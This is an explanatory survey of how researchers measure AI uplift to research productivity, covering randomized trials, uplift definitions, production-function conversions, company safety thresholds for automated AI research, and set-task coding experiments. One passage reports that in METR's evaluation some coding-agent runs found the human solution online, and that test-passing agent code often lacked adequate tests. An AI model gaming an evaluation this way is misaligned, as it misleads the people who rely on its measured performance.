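# Study designs and metrics for measuring AI uplift to research productivity

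## Why AI's effect on research productivity is hard to measure

Research productivity is the amount of useful research people do with a given amount of time and money. AI systems that write code and run experiments have become common tools in technical research, especially at the companies that build AI, and there is now a small literature on how much these tools add. Its central quantity is *uplift*, the factor by which AI changes the time, value, output or pace of some work compared with the same work without AI. For example, a speed uplift of 2 means that a set of tasks takes half as long.

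Published estimates are far apart:

- Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial in which programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.
- METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, whose median self-reported speed gain was 3x.
- According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024.

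Tasks that take 19% longer correspond to a speed uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84, so the highest of these figures is more than nine times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the trial used tools from early 2025, while the survey asked about March 2026, after AI had improved considerably. The figures also measure different things (hours worked, guesses about hours, and lines of code), and Anthropic itself expects the eightfold figure to overstate the productivity gain. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap reflects a real difference in usefulness and how much comes from the method.

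### The missing comparison

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants a program that checks whether a newly trained model has got worse at arithmetic. She uses a coding agent, an AI system that plans, edits and runs code over many steps with limited human input. She describes the program, the agent writes it, she corrects two mistakes, and after fifty minutes it works. How much faster did the agent make her?

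To answer, she has to divide the time the task would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI, and she only knows the second number. What would have happened without the tool is the *counterfactual*. Nobody ever observes it for the same piece of work, so even a detailed record of her afternoon would not include it. Her speed uplift was 3.6 if she would have needed three hours without AI, but only 1.2 if she would have needed one.

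When a programmer has written a program with AI, the obvious ways to estimate how long it would have taken her without AI are all flawed. She could write it again by hand, but she now knows where the mistakes lie, so the second attempt would go too quickly. A colleague could write it without AI, but may work at a different speed. She could look up how long a similar program took her two years ago, but she has two more years of experience now, and the older program may have been easier. She could also guess, as surveys ask people to do, but METR warns that there are reasons to distrust people's answers to such counterfactual questions.

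She also might not have written the program at all without the agent. She might have looked over a dozen of the model's answers by eye and moved on. In that case, AI did not save her the three hours, because she would never have spent them.

### Random assignment

Experimenters cannot measure AI's effect on a single task, but they can estimate its average effect over many tasks.

A study that assigns access to AI by chance is a *randomized controlled trial*. For example, a researcher lists forty tasks that she already plans to do, tosses a coin for each to decide whether she may use AI, and records how long each one takes. Because the toss doesn't depend on how hard a task is or how well it suits AI, the two groups of tasks will usually be similar in both respects. The tasks done without AI therefore show roughly how long the others would have taken without it. If the AI tasks average 66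 minutes and the rest average 60, AI made the work take 10% longer. Becker and colleagues define the effect as the expected time with AI allowed divided by the expected time with AI disallowed, minus one, so −50% means that tasks take half as long.

If a researcher chooses which tasks to do with AI, instead of having them assigned at random, she might give it her short, dull tasks, which would make AI look very helpful. She might instead use it only when she is stuck, which would make AI seem to slow her down. In both cases, her averages would mix the tool's effect with the differences between the tasks, and no amount of extra data would separate them.

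Becker and colleagues had developers define each task before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. This order matters because AI can change the amount of output without changing the amount of work done. With AI, people may write longer code that does the same job, or split one job into several. Developers could also choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, if they expected no help from it. The study therefore measured the effect of having AI available, which can differ from the effect of using it.

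### Reading a confidence interval

If coin tosses decide which of forty tasks are done with AI, the three worst tasks might all be assigned to the side without it, making AI look better than it is. Luck matters less as the number of tasks grows, and a *confidence interval* is a range that shows how much uncertainty it still leaves in the result. Researchers usually report a 95% interval. If many teams repeated the same experiment and computed their intervals in the same way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average effect.

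METR (2026) gives an interval of +2% to +39% for the 19% increase in task time with AI. The data are compatible with AI adding almost nothing to the time a task takes, or adding nearly two fifths. They fit poorly with a speed-up, though zero is only just outside the interval. An interval of −10% to +48% would have left open whether AI helped or hurt. Readers of such studies often wrongly take a result like that to show that AI makes no difference.

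The interval accounts only for chance, so it does not widen if the developers misjudge their own hours or if the experimenters have recruited the wrong people. Researchers use two other terms for these concerns.

*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study gets the effect right for the people and tasks in it. Random assignment is meant to ensure internal validity but does not guarantee it. If people drop the hardest tasks when they are assigned to work without AI, the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable.

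*External validity* is the degree to which a result carries over to other people, tasks and tools, and random assignment does not improve it. The developers in the 19% trial were experienced and worked on large, mature projects that they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that their result does not show that AI is useless in other settings, or in the same setting with later models. A reader could accept the 19% figure and still learn little about a team training a frontier model at the end of 2026.

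### What AI research and development consists of

Most attempts to measure uplift look at programming, which leaves good records but is only one part of a researcher's job. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to describe the whole job. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task, but its entries for computer scientists are too vague to be useful here (one task is to analyse problems involving "computer hardware and software"). Epoch AI therefore compiled more than sixty narrower tasks and sorted them into six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the scheme to the company's own researchers and lists the six phases as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

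The arithmetic problem from earlier illustrates them. Somebody first *decides* that the suspected weakness deserves two weeks of work and a share of the company's computing power, and that another project will have to wait. *Designing* turns the suspicion into an idea precise enough to test, with a specification of what to build. *Building* produces the code and datasets, and includes the researcher's fifty minutes with her agent. *Running* means watching training and evaluation runs for signs of failure, restoring the ones that break, and keeping large clusters of machines working. *Analysing* means working out what the results mean and whether an apparent improvement is real. Finally, *communicating* means reporting the findings to the people who decide what comes next.

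*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop, instead divides the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power, while research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and collect data. Epoch AI presents its list as a first attempt, drawn from earlier literature and brainstorming, and notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. But in all of these accounts, a lot of the work is not coding.

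Suppose building takes up 40 of every 100 hours of a team's work, and AI makes building four times as fast but changes nothing else. The same work would then take 70 hours, an uplift of about 1.4. Even if building took no time at all, the other 60 hours would remain, and the uplift would still be below 1.7. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once engineers were producing more code. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, with computing power as another limit. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of coding speed could therefore greatly overstate the effect on research. It could also miss gains if AI helps with analysis or design in ways that counting code doesn't capture.

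### Who needs the answer

AI companies have written uplift into their safety policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect, relative to 2024, equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The company must then have stronger security. One sign of the "Critical" level is that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets critical capability levels for machine-learning research.

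Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that a model meets if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain overall, so a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that, so a company could know its researchers' productivity gain exactly and still be unsure whether it had met the threshold. An earlier wording made it possible to confuse doubled productivity with doubled progress, and Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April. Two months earlier, the company had written that confidently ruling out its previous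 threshold was becoming increasingly difficult, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Governments need to know AI's effect on research productivity for other decisions, such as what companies should have to report and whether the law should require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, both mentioned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026 Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures from companies, and that new transparency rules in California and the European Union did little to change this. OpenAI has since said that companies should have to publicly track how close they are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

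Forecasters want to know how soon AI research could run without people. According to Epoch AI, they have mostly extended trends in things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Better measurements might not end their disagreements. Toner and colleagues point out that optimists and sceptics about rapid acceleration start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both may be able to fit the same new data into their views.

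### Why benchmark scores do not supply it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a standard way of grading the answers. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and many scores are available for new models. But a score measures how well an AI system solves the test problems, while uplift is the difference between a person's or team's work with AI and without it. A model might solve nine problems in ten and still save its user no time, if the user has to check all ten answers to find the wrong one.

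Toner and colleagues note that benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and success criteria because these are easier to write and grade. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy, so deciding what to research and how remains largely untested. Anthropic, which benefits commercially from high benchmark scores, also holds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

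AI's effect on research productivity is hard to infer from how fast models improve, an alternative to studying workers that METR (2026) considers in a July note. Models also improve because companies hire more people and buy more computing power, so an analyst must first estimate those contributions and separate them out. The evidence also comes late, since it appears only when a finished model already has the new capabilities.

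### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have therefore turned to several more direct methods. Set-task experiments give everyone the same assignment and compare people who have AI with people who do not. Randomized field trials assign AI access at random during real work, by task, person, team or period. Output counts compare how much code or how many pull requests (proposed bundles of code changes) people produce before and after they start using AI. Activity records, such as screen recordings and the logs that software tools keep automatically, show how people spend their working hours. Some studies ask workers, or an AI model, to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Other studies test whether AI can help with research tasks other than coding, such as choosing the next experiment or interpreting a result. Audits inside AI companies draw on records and staff that outsiders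 normally cannot access.

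## Definitions of uplift in time, value, labour and overall progress

These methods do not all estimate the same kind of uplift, so their estimates for one researcher can differ and all be correct. *Formal Uplift*, by METR economists Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), distinguishes three kinds, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, half on analysis and half on code. Without AI, one unit of either takes her an hour, so she produces 20 units of each. Let the value of her week be the square root of the product of the two quantities, which is √(20 × 20) = 20. An uneven week is worth less, since 10 units of analysis and 30 of code would give only about 17. AI then lets her write code four times as fast but doesn't speed up her analysis. Her best plan is still to split her time equally, so she now produces 20 units of analysis and 80 of code.

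- *Uplift on old tasks* is the factor by which AI speeds up the work she would have done without it. Her old week would now take 20 hours of analysis and 5 of code, and 40/25 = 1.6.
- *Uplift in value* is the worth of her week with AI divided by its worth without AI. The new week is worth √(20 × 80) = 40, so her value uplift is 2.0.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the factor by which AI speeds up the work she now chooses to do. Without AI, 20 units of analysis and 80 of code would have taken 100 hours, and 100/40 = 2.5.

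Both 1.6 and 2.5 are speed uplifts, and they differ only in the list of tasks. A claim that AI makes somebody "2.5 times faster" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose list was used.

### Why the three come in this order

Cunningham and Whitfill show that, under certain assumptions, the order is always the same: uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks. Let *a* be the hours that a unit of some task takes without AI and *b* the hours it takes with AI. Let *p* be the amount of that task in the old week and *q* the amount in the new one. Adding up over all tasks (Σ),

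uplift on old tasks = Σ*ap* / Σ*bp*

uplift on new tasks = Σ*aq* / Σ*bq*

With AI, the researcher's old mix takes 25 hours, so in 40 hours she could do 1.6 times as much of it. That would be 32 units of each kind, with a value of 32. She chooses a different mix because it is worth more to her, so her value uplift must be at least 1.6.

The upper limit comes from reversing the argument. Without AI, she could have kept the proportions of her new mix and produced 8 units of analysis and 32 of code in forty hours, worth √(8 × 32) = 16. She chose an equal split instead because it was worth more, at 20. Her new week is 2.5 times as valuable as the 16 she could have produced, so it must be less than 2.5 times as valuable as the 20 she did produce. Economists find the same pair of inequalities when they measure the cost of living, where the answer depends on whether they price the old shopping basket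 or the new one.

This argument requires that doubling every quantity doubles the value, as it does under the square-root rule. It also requires that the researcher divides her time optimally and correctly judges how much AI helps with each task.

The philosopher Toby Ord criticized the pair's assumptions about utility functions, which assign a value to each mix of work. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the pair acknowledged the simplification but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. That seems right, provided "value" is defined carefully. If the value of a week is the fourth root of the product, for example, each extra unit of output, of any kind, is worth less than the last. The value of the researcher's week then rises by a factor of only 1.4, which is less than her uplift on old tasks, so the inequality fails.

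Measuring value in hours fixes this. *Formal Uplift* compares the least time she would need to reach a given level of value without AI and with it. Without AI, she would need 80 hours to match her new week, twice what she works, whichever root one takes. For less simple preferences, the answer can depend on whether one matches the old week or the new week. Matching the old week gives at least the uplift on old tasks, and matching the new week gives at most the uplift on new tasks. Both halves of the inequality therefore still hold, though the uplift in value may differ slightly between them.

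The assumption about good judgement is harder to drop. If the researcher enjoys using her coding agent so much that she spends 36 hours on code and 4 on analysis, she produces 144 units of code and 4 of analysis, and her week is worth 24. That is a value uplift of 1.2, although her uplift on old tasks is still 1.6 and her uplift on new tasks has risen to 3.7. METR lists other ways the order could fail. People may spend time on a tool now because they expect to be good at it later, and there is no agreed way to divide a working day into tasks. People also act on the uplift they believe they have, and the developers in Becker and colleagues' trial overestimated theirs by about 40 percentage points.

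### Cadillac tasks

The three measures are similar when AI's effect is modest, but they diverge quickly as it grows. If AI made coding a hundred times as fast, the researcher's uplift on old tasks would be 1.98, just under the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets. Her value uplift would be 10, and her uplift on new tasks would be more than 50.

The extreme case is work that somebody does only because AI has made it faster, which Cunningham and Whitfill call a *Cadillac task*. The image comes from an earlier draft. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI to a drop in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, with other car prices unchanged. Toyota drivers who switch to Cadillacs have not saved the difference between the old and new Cadillac prices, because they were not buying Cadillacs at the old price.

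Whitfill began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one at the first attempt. The apps would have taken months by hand. He had built almost none before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him relative to the effort. Cunningham describes spending five minutes a day using a chatbot for literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. Measured by how long the work would take without the chatbot, he does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he thinks his real gain is far smaller.

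A few hours of work that would have taken far longer without AI can account for most of a week's measured uplift. In METR's example, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9. The new-task measure can therefore overstate value without limit.

Cadillac tasks still have some value. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, describes colleagues generating diagrams of a project's dependencies or redoing all of its statistics for a single check. If AI makes this code less than 25 times as fast to write, and people still choose to spend an hour on it over an hour of ordinary coding, each unit must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of a unit of code they would have written by hand. This lower bound is small, and it again relies on people choosing sensibly.

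Nobody knows how common Cadillac tasks are. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that they are widespread, and that they partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. METR's survey gives some support, since respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x but put the gain in the value of their work at between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected a bigger gap. Another METR exercise estimated that AI sped up seven of its technical staff by a factor of 1.5 to 13, counting only tasks they had done with a coding agent. Its author treats that range as a soft upper limit on their uplift, which is reasonable because both the choice of task and the choice to use AI favour a high number. METR (2026) puts the true multiplier substantially lower.

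### Throughput and labour equivalents

A *throughput multiplier* is the number of units a person finishes in a period with AI, divided by the number without it. The units might be pull requests, lines of code or experiments. The researcher in the example has a throughput multiplier of 4 for code and 1 for analysis, both of which differ from her value uplift of 2. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is a throughput multiplier.

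Throughput also differs from speed, because people change how long they spend on a kind of work. The multiplier for code output is the multiplier for code per hour times the ratio of new to old coding hours. A programmer who becomes four times as fast and halves her coding hours produces only twice as much code, though she may be getting much more done overall.

*Labour equivalents* express AI's help as a number of workers. For example, METR asked in its survey how many copies of the respondent, without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. The question is appealing because managers make similar decisions, but ten people are not the same as one person working ten times as fast.

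Much research is sequential. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next cannot have a colleague run the next one at the same time. If she worked ten times as fast, she would complete ten rounds of experiments, learning from each, in the time ten researchers at normal speed would take to complete one round of ten variants. The ten researchers would also spend part of their time explaining things to one another.

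Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes serial from parallel labour acceleration by considering what would compensate a company for losing all its AI tools. Serial labour acceleration is the X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping the tools and losing them but having everyone there work X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It corresponds to *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's effective output with computing power held fixed. Parallel labour acceleration is the X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping the tools and losing them but having X times as many people of similar skill.

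To convert a count of copies into researcher uplift, forecasters often raise the number of workers to a power below one. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies in a way that implies a power of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Ten times the staff would increase speed about fivefold at 0.7 (10^0.7 ≈ 5.0) but only twofold at 0.3. They chose these values for a thought experiment rather than estimating them from company records, but it is clear enough that a count of copies will normally exceed researcher uplift. METR expected people's answers to show this pattern but did not clearly find it, which suggests that respondents were not thinking about the difference.

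Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model without saying which quantity it meant. Greenblatt wrote that a true researcher uplift of 4 would shorten his median forecast for an automated coder from four years to about 1.3. But if the employees meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, the figure was an uplift on new tasks, and Cadillac tasks could account for much of it.

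Agent-hours, the total time that AI agents spend running, measure input. If five agents work all night on an idea that the team drops in the morning, they add perhaps fifty agent-hours but contribute nothing to the research. A better model might do the same job in a tenth of the time, so agent-hours would fall even though the tool had improved. The share of code that AI writes is also hard to interpret, because people may spend hours working out what to ask for. Greenblatt notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be much less useful than a tenfold researcher uplift.

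### From faster coding to researcher uplift

To get from a gain in one kind of work to a gain in research as a whole, economists use a *production function*, a formula that takes the amounts of each input and gives the resulting output. The simplest, named Cobb-Douglas after the two people who popularized it, is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of everything else, each as a multiple of its level before AI. β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If AI makes coding *g* times as fast and changes nothing else, the best division of time stays the same and researcher uplift is *g*^β. In the example above, β = 0.5, so coding four times as fast gives an uplift of 4^0.5 = 2.

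Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to the question of how well code can stand in for other work. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, leaves the answer open:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The new symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution. Roughly, it is the percentage by which people increase their code relative to other work when code becomes 1% cheaper by comparison. If σ is near 0, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without extra analysis. If σ is very large, they are interchangeable. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. For a researcher who divides her time optimally, uplift is

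U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

If she spent half her old week on code and coding becomes four times as fast, U is 1.6 when σ is close to 0, 1.8 at σ = 0.5, 2 at σ = 1 and 2.5 at σ = 2. As σ grows further, U approaches 4 because she moves all her time from analysis to code. The value of 1.6 again matches Amdahl's law and equals the uplift on old tasks.

Estimated uplift also depends on whether the share of time spent on a task is measured before or after AI adoption. Cunningham calculates the effect of AI making a tenth of somebody's work five times as fast. If coding took up a tenth of her time before AI, her output rises by 8.7% when σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, is near 0, and by 40% when σ is 2. If coding takes up a tenth of her time after she adopts AI, her output rises by 40% when σ is near 0 and by 8.7% when σ is 2. When coding substitutes well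 for other work, she spends more hours on it once it is faster, so its share of her time must have been much smaller before AI. An analyst who observes both shares can work out σ, but most studies record only one.

A constant σ is doubtful when the change is large. Cunningham imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A small fall in price would not have led anyone to build with gold instead of steel, but a fall that big might. Similarly, Whitfill ignored several improvements in coding tools before he started making apps. Cunningham would prefer to measure how much time people spend on a task at every level of cost, but that would take far more data than anybody has published.

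### From researcher uplift to overall acceleration

*Overall acceleration* is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's or field's capability progress. It depends on computing power as well as on researchers, and measuring it requires a unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* uses *effective compute*, the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold. Progress is three times as fast when three years' worth of growth in effective compute happens in one year.

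A definition of uplift also has to specify a baseline and a cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress as relative to the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Isolating AI's contribution changes the figure. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

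Greenblatt offers a rough conversion from researcher uplift, again of the Cobb-Douglas form:

P = L^0.55 × K^0.45

In the formula P = L^0.55 × K^0.45, P is the factor by which the pace of research progress changes, L is researcher uplift, and K is the factor by which computing power for experiments changes. The exponents add up to one, so if researchers work ten times as fast and have ten times the computing power, progress is ten times as fast. If computing power is fixed, K is 1, and a researcher uplift of 3.52 roughly doubles the pace of progress (3.52^0.55 ≈ 2). The uplift of 2.83 that Kwa infers from Anthropic's code output multiplies the pace by about 1.77.

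Kwa treats these results as overall research and development. Greenblatt applies the formula only to algorithmic progress, which he thinks makes up about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. He therefore puts overall acceleration at ⅔ × P + ⅓, where P is the acceleration of algorithmic progress. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.5, and doubling the overall rate takes an uplift of about 5.3 instead of 3.52.

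The exponents are one forecaster's judgement, and he finds it somewhat plausible that labour's exponent is 0.7 and the other 0.3, or the reverse. Doubling algorithmic progress takes an uplift of 2.7 if labour's exponent is 0.7, but about 10 if it is 0.3. Estimates from other models differ even more. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring an uplift of about 8 to double overall progress. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 if the observed uplift is its fourfold figure.

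Much of the disagreement is about how much limited computing power would hold back faster researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that it would not hold them back much. They imagine a company with the same computing power as a normal one but a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and no above-average researchers. Most people expect that company to do far worse. If so, labour matters, and it would be odd for a large increase in labour to achieve almost nothing.

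One objection is that companies already balance labour and computing power, so a large increase in one alone might add little. Similarly, a farmer with enough water for her land would lose most of her wheat if the water ran out, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt replies that computing power in AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025 without the field getting stuck in this way, so today's balance is unlikely to be special. That is a reasonable argument against an abrupt ceiling, but it doesn't establish whether the exponent on labour is 0.55 or 0.3. An experiment that varied researchers' computing power and AI access separately would provide better evidence.

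The formula also leaves out diminishing returns, the tendency for each improvement to be harder to find than the last. It describes the pace at one moment, and Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Growth in computing power also makes real trends harder to interpret. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which on these exponents multiplies research input by 1.6 even without help from AI.

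### Matching quantities to evidence

| Quantity | Question it answers | Evidence that can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | How much faster does AI make the work people would have done anyway? | Randomized trials on tasks that people choose without AI in mind; set-task experiments, if the tasks resemble that work |
| Uplift on new tasks | How much longer would today's work take without AI? | Activity records combined with estimates of time without AI |
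| Value uplift | How much more is a week's work worth? | Trials that randomize people or teams and judge the worth of their output; careful surveys of workers and managers; limits from the two speed measures |
| Throughput multiplier | How many more units do people finish? | Counts of pull requests, code or experiments, with a comparison group |
| Labour equivalent | How many workers without AI would replace one worker with it? | Surveys of staff and managers; comparisons of teams of different sizes |
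| Agent-hours | How much AI labour goes in? | Telemetry, the data that tools record automatically |
| Researcher uplift | How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to match current output? | Value uplift measured with computing power fixed; output counts plus a production function; surveys inside companies |
| Overall acceleration | How much faster do AI capabilities improve because of AI? | Trends in effective compute, after subtracting growth in staff and computing power; audits inside companies; researcher uplift plus contested exponents |

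## Experiments with tasks set by the researchers

In a set-task experiment, researchers give all participants the same task, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and compare how long the two groups take and how good their work is. Participants can't save easier tasks for the AI, since they all do the same one. They also have to meet the same standard for finishing, usually a set of automatic tests that the program must pass. Other researchers can repeat the experiment with a newer model.

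The drawback is that the researchers choose the task, which may not resemble the work that people would have done anyway.

### Two early trials

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Everyone had to write a toy web server, a program that reads a request for a file and returns the right response. The researchers timed each programmer until the program passed twelve tests, which the programmers could see. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

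Thirty-five people in each group finished, after an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. Copilot cut the time by 55.8%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 89%. That is a speed uplift of 2.3, with an interval from about 1.3 to 9. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this one exercise produced the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, and that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain.

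In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google (2024) adapted the web-server task to make it more like work at a large company. They asked 96 Google engineers to edit ten files of unfamiliar code, 474 lines in all, so that a service would record its messages in Google's storage system. Half the engineers could use three AI features that completed, adapted or wrote code. The task again ended when all the tests passed.

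Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, an uplift of about 1.3. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it just includes zero. Individual times ranged from 4 minutes to 4.5 hours, and with so much variation it would take roughly 700 engineers to narrow the interval to about 10% either way.

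Paradis and colleagues think their effect was smaller mainly because they studied Google staff instead of freelancers with very mixed experience. They may be right, but the two trials' intervals overlap between 21% and 40%, so chance could explain much of the difference. Both trials came from companies that make the tools.

### Trials with coding agents

Those tools only helped people write code. A coding agent can work while its user does something else, so it is less clear what researchers should time.

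Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, asked 20 students who regularly used Copilot to do one task with it and another of the same type with an agent called OpenHands. They solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. For the correct solutions, the students spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. Including the time the agent spent working raises its total to 27.9 minutes. The agent's speed uplift over Copilot is therefore 2.0 if users can do something equally useful while they wait, and 0.9 if they only wait.

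These figures are rough because the Copilot result is based on only five correct solutions from 20 students. The researchers also picked problems that existing agents could not solve alone, which probably lowered the agent's score.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their code, while the other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the program without the agent, they scored only slightly higher than the other group. Measuring only the first task would have shown that the agent's users were faster, but not that they understood their code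 less well.

Neither trial had a group without AI. Both trials show how much better an agent is than an older or weaker tool, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 55.8% or the 21%. Balepur and colleagues chose a restricted chatbot as the comparison partly because people told not to use AI often use it anyway.

### How set tasks differ from real work

A set task is usually new to every participant, which probably favours AI, because AI can save a newcomer a lot of reading that an expert on the project wouldn't need to do. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial worked on projects they knew well, and they took 19% longer with AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the contrast with the Copilot trial to task complexity. But the two trials also differed in their participants, tools and criteria for completing a task,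 so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

Unfamiliar material does not guarantee a gain from AI either. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial by Anthropic, had developers learn a programming library that was new to them, and AI did not save a significant amount of time on average. UT Austin's *AI & Our Work* puts the saving at about two minutes. It also reports that, among the 52 junior engineers in the trial, those who used AI scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of the material than those who did not.

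Instructions in experiments are also unusually complete. The web-server assignment specified the response to each kind of error, down to the blank lines at the end. Chen and colleagues found that students typically pasted the task description straight into the tool, which works only when the description contains everything the tool needs. Ordinary requests leave out what everyone on a project knows. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an observation of 19 developers who used Cursor, an AI code editor. The main barrier to using the agent well was that it lacked this unwritten knowledge. Complete instructions therefore tend to make uplift look larger than it would be at work.

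Participants also work alone. At a company, people spend part of their time agreeing on what to build and answering reviewers' questions, and by Amdahl's law that part limits the overall uplift. This work may even take longer with AI, if people understand their code less and need more time to explain it. However, a participant with only one task cannot do other work while the agent runs, as she might in her job, so the experiment may miss some of the benefit.

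Finally, a model's training data may include the task or its solution. Small web servers are a common exercise, and Chen and colleagues took their problems from public benchmarks. Tessl, which sells a coding agent, reports that OpenAI now considers one of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, a limited measure of frontier progress, partly for this reason. A model trained on the answer will save more time than it would on new work. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but then other researchers can't check whether the tasks were realistic.

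### Passing the tests and getting the code merged

Automated tests check whether a program does what it should. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR has twice measured how much these two standards differ.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (requested fixes or features) from two of the projects in the 19% trial. Each issue had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then examined 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. In all four passing attempts, the agent had not written adequate tests, and three lacked proper documentation.

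The reviewers guessed that the passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, and that the average for all 15 attempts was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. Still, 42 minutes is more than half of 1.3 hours, and it leaves out the time a user would spend giving instructions and working out what was wrong. METR discarded a few other runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

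In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code. Because maintainers don't always agree with one another, METR also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose code maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

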